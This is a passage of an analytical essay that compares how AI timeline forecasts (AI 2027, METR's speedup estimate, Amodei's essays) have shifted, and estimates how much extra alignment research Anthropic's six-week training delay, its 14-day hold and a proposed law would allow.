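|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| April 2025 | Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2032 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
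| Spring 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Before METR's November report | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 |
| After METR's report | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Lifland's move from 2030 to mid-2032 understates how much he had lengthened his forecast, because the first date was for a superhuman coder and the second was for an automated coder, which is easier to reach. Eleven months later he expected a much more capable system in 2027, more than five years before his date for the automated coder.

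Part of the lengthening in 2025 came from fixing the bug in the old multipliers. If AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrived, the team meant the multiplier to be 1.87 halfway there, but its code gave 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the bug changed the median by about nine months.

The sceptic Gary Marcus took the longer dates as a vindication. In November 2025 he wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that artificial general intelligence wasn't coming in 2027 and that even Kokotajlo now doubted it would come this decade. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that news articles about their new model had made "substantial errors".

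A model's output can differ from its author's own forecast. In April 2025 Lifland's two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028, but his own median was 2030 because he allowed for things the models left out. When the new model put the automation of coding three to five years later, his own date moved by less because it was already later than the old models' medians.

Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February the authors judged that progress was running at about two-thirds of the story's pace. At that pace from April 2025, the superhuman coder would arrive in early 2028 and superintelligence in about April 2029, 16 months later than in the story.

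The forecast dates then moved earlier. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved more than a year earlier, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) described timelines as only "slightly shorter". METR's report in November had a much larger effect. Zvi reports that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the kind of acceleration that the benchmark trends showed.

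Someone who gave an event a 4% chance should change their mind a lot if it really happened. But METR's estimate depends on a statistical assumption and covers one company. Zvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline.

### The story's multiplier in late 2026

In the story, the progress multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and reaches 2 by January 2027. METR's estimate for October 2026 was also about 2, but it is a rate of overall progress, not a progress multiplier, so the similar figures don't by themselves show that the story is on schedule.

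If algorithms supply half of progress, AI's contribution to METR's figure equals a multiplier of 2.4, which the story reaches in early 2027. The same conversion turns METR's range of 1.3 to 3 into multipliers of about 1.5 to 4.2. Anthropic could therefore have been slightly behind the story, or already at the story's speed for March 2027.

AI Futures Project concluded that the acceleration was five months ahead of the story. With the conversion above, the lead is closer to three or four months. The story's footnote uses a rougher conversion, which may explain the difference.

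A speedup ahead of the story's schedule doesn't mean AI's abilities are ahead too. In the story, the multiplier of 4 comes from a superhuman coder, whereas AI at Anthropic still mostly assists people. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time, which grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the story implies.

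Naam's evidence and METR's are consistent if weaker AI than the authors imagined is enough to speed up research this much, or if Anthropic's models improved quickly on tasks with clear answers and much less on messy ones. The first explanation would strengthen the case for the story's fast takeoff, and the second would weaken it.

The authors published wide intervals, corrected their errors and revised their dates when evidence came in. But they also moved a median by several years within one year, so any single date from them deserves little weight.

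### Amodei's decade and his extra year or two

In October 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. Anthropic later predicted it by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* rated about 6% likely. In January 2026 Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, as quoted by Lockwood, that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from building its successor by itself. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if existing trends held for "a year or two longer".

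These dates fit each other reasonably well. The earliest one has nearly passed, but he had only called it a possibility.

His date for curing diseases has shifted more subtly. In 2024 he counted the 5 to 10 years of fast progress from the arrival of powerful AI. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", that is, between 2031 and 2036. In the same essay he called for AI models to improve more slowly, and argued that even "an extra year or two" before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

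If powerful AI would otherwise arrive in mid-2028 and the extra time delays it by one or two years, research at ten times the old pace would produce only 12 to 22 years' worth of progress by September 2031, and 62 to 72 years' worth by September 2036. The call for more time is therefore compatible with the long end of his range for medicine but hardly with the short end. His best reply is that slowing the newest models wouldn't stop doctors and biologists from using existing ones.

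By his own figures, each year of delay in starting the tenfold period means nine fewer years' worth of medical progress by any later date. He evidently thinks the reduction in risk is worth that loss.

### What each delay buys

On 30 November Amodei (2026) announced what Anthropic would do itself and proposed principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Amodei suggested the law should set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days.

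Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Model to estimate how much each step would delay dangerous AI. The second column of the table shows the delay, which is also the amount of extra alignment research it allows at the ordinary pace. The other columns show the amount it allows if AI makes that research four or ten times as fast.

| Step | At the ordinary pace | At 4 times | At 10 times |
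|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay, if everything slips by six weeks | 6 weeks | 24 weeks | 60 weeks |
| Six-week training delay, in Lifland's model | 2 to 3 days | 8 to 12 days | 20 to 30 days |
| 14-day hold, measured to a superhuman AI researcher | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 14-day hold, measured to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | 16 weeks | 40 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, measured to a superhuman AI researcher | 2 months | 8 months | 20 months |
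| 60- to 90-day wait, measured to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | 14 to 20 months | 35 to 50 months |
| An extra year or two | 1 to 2 years | 4 to 8 years | 10 to 20 years |

The six-week delay has so little effect in the model because Anthropic's other research continues during the wait, which lets the later run start with better algorithms. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

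The 14-day hold has a larger effect because it applies again to every new model. Anthropic's three unreleased models came roughly a month apart. If each had advanced the frontier, the hold would have kept the newest model out of capabilities research for almost half the time. As models arrive faster, a fixed 14-day hold takes up more of the time between them. Lifland's estimate assumes Anthropic keeps the hold throughout the takeoff, but Amodei calls it an experiment.

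Amodei called the six weeks "substantial", reasoning that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks can be a large setback for a company in a close race and still give safety researchers little extra time, so he and Lifland can both be right.

The delay may also help by putting more people on alignment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic is moving technical staff to security and alignment during the six weeks. If that doubled the alignment staff, it would add six weeks of work at the ordinary pace, many times the gain from the delay itself in the model.

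The software blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check the 14 days. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its October stock-market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real, but Anthropic had decided on it at least a month before the essay.

The steps Amodei has specified would add less time than he wants. Even the proposed law would add at most about five months in Lifland's model, less than half of one extra year. Amodei argues that a government agency could lengthen the waiting period substantially, and that the law would also slow companies whose safeguards hadn't kept up. Lifland's figures don't include either effect.

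China is the harder problem. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If American companies took an extra year or two and Chinese companies didn't slow down, that lead would disappear before the extra time ran out. So he needs an agreement with China or a way to slow it, and he has called for both talks and export controls on chips. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, which would leave more time to slow down. Lifland thinks international coordination is probably necessary.

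### Whether the safety essays leave enough time

The forum contributor who imagined 300 researchers working for 500 years hoped for a delay of one to three years. Three years at ten times the ordinary pace would produce only 30 of the 500 years of work. Finishing in two years would require a speed-up of 250, the multiplier that Kokotajlo and Lifland give to a superintelligent AI researcher. But the contributor was discussing AI of roughly human ability, so most of the gain would have to come from running very many copies.

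The 2023 writer from Open Philanthropy proposed a way to get that many, which would yield about 19,000 researcher-years for each month of a cautious group's lead. Meeting the 500-year guess would take eight months of lead. If the leading American company is three months ahead, it would get about 56,000 researcher-years, a little over a third of the total needed. If all the American companies stopped together and were 6 to 12 months ahead of China, they would get between 112,000 and 225,000.

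So the total fits only if competing companies cooperate, put all their computing power into alignment and can divide the work among thousands of AI researchers. The calculation is consistent, because the writer specified a group several months ahead of everyone else, but the writer gives no reason to expect such a group to exist.

In 2025, the participant who planned to hand safety work over to AI in late 2030 had a consistent schedule, with 9.5 years' worth of work in the five years before the handover. One of those years has now passed at the ordinary pace. If the handover has to happen by the end of 2027, as it might under AI Futures Project's latest dates, the remaining 8.5 years of work would have to fit into 2027. That would take an 8.5-fold speed-up, but the participant had expected at most a fourfold one before the handover.

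The participant could reply that AI arriving in 2027 would also speed up safety research by then. That is plausible, but the speedup may still come too late to be useful. According to *The Checklist*, an essay on what succeeding at AI safety will involve, the period in which AI speeds up both capabilities and safety research will probably begin gradually but may end abruptly. A plan that needs research to run at 8.5 times the ordinary pace for all of 2027 would fail if that period ended in September.

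Amodei and the more pessimistic writers disagree about how much work is left, and converting their estimates to the same units does not remove that disagreement. At ten times the ordinary pace, Amodei's extra year or two would produce 10 to 20 years of alignment research. He believes this would greatly reduce the risk, and in his November essay he writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". If the 500-year guess were right, 20 years of research would be 4% of what was needed. Lifland doubts that even a year or two of AI-assisted research would show with high confidence how to align superintelligence, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

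Amodei's strongest argument is that today's models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong, which earlier researchers didn't have, so past progress might be a poor guide to how fast the field can move now. He may also be thinking of making the next few generations of AI reliable, a much smaller task than aligning something far smarter than people. But Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely. The contributor who gave the 500-year figure didn't explain how they reached it either.
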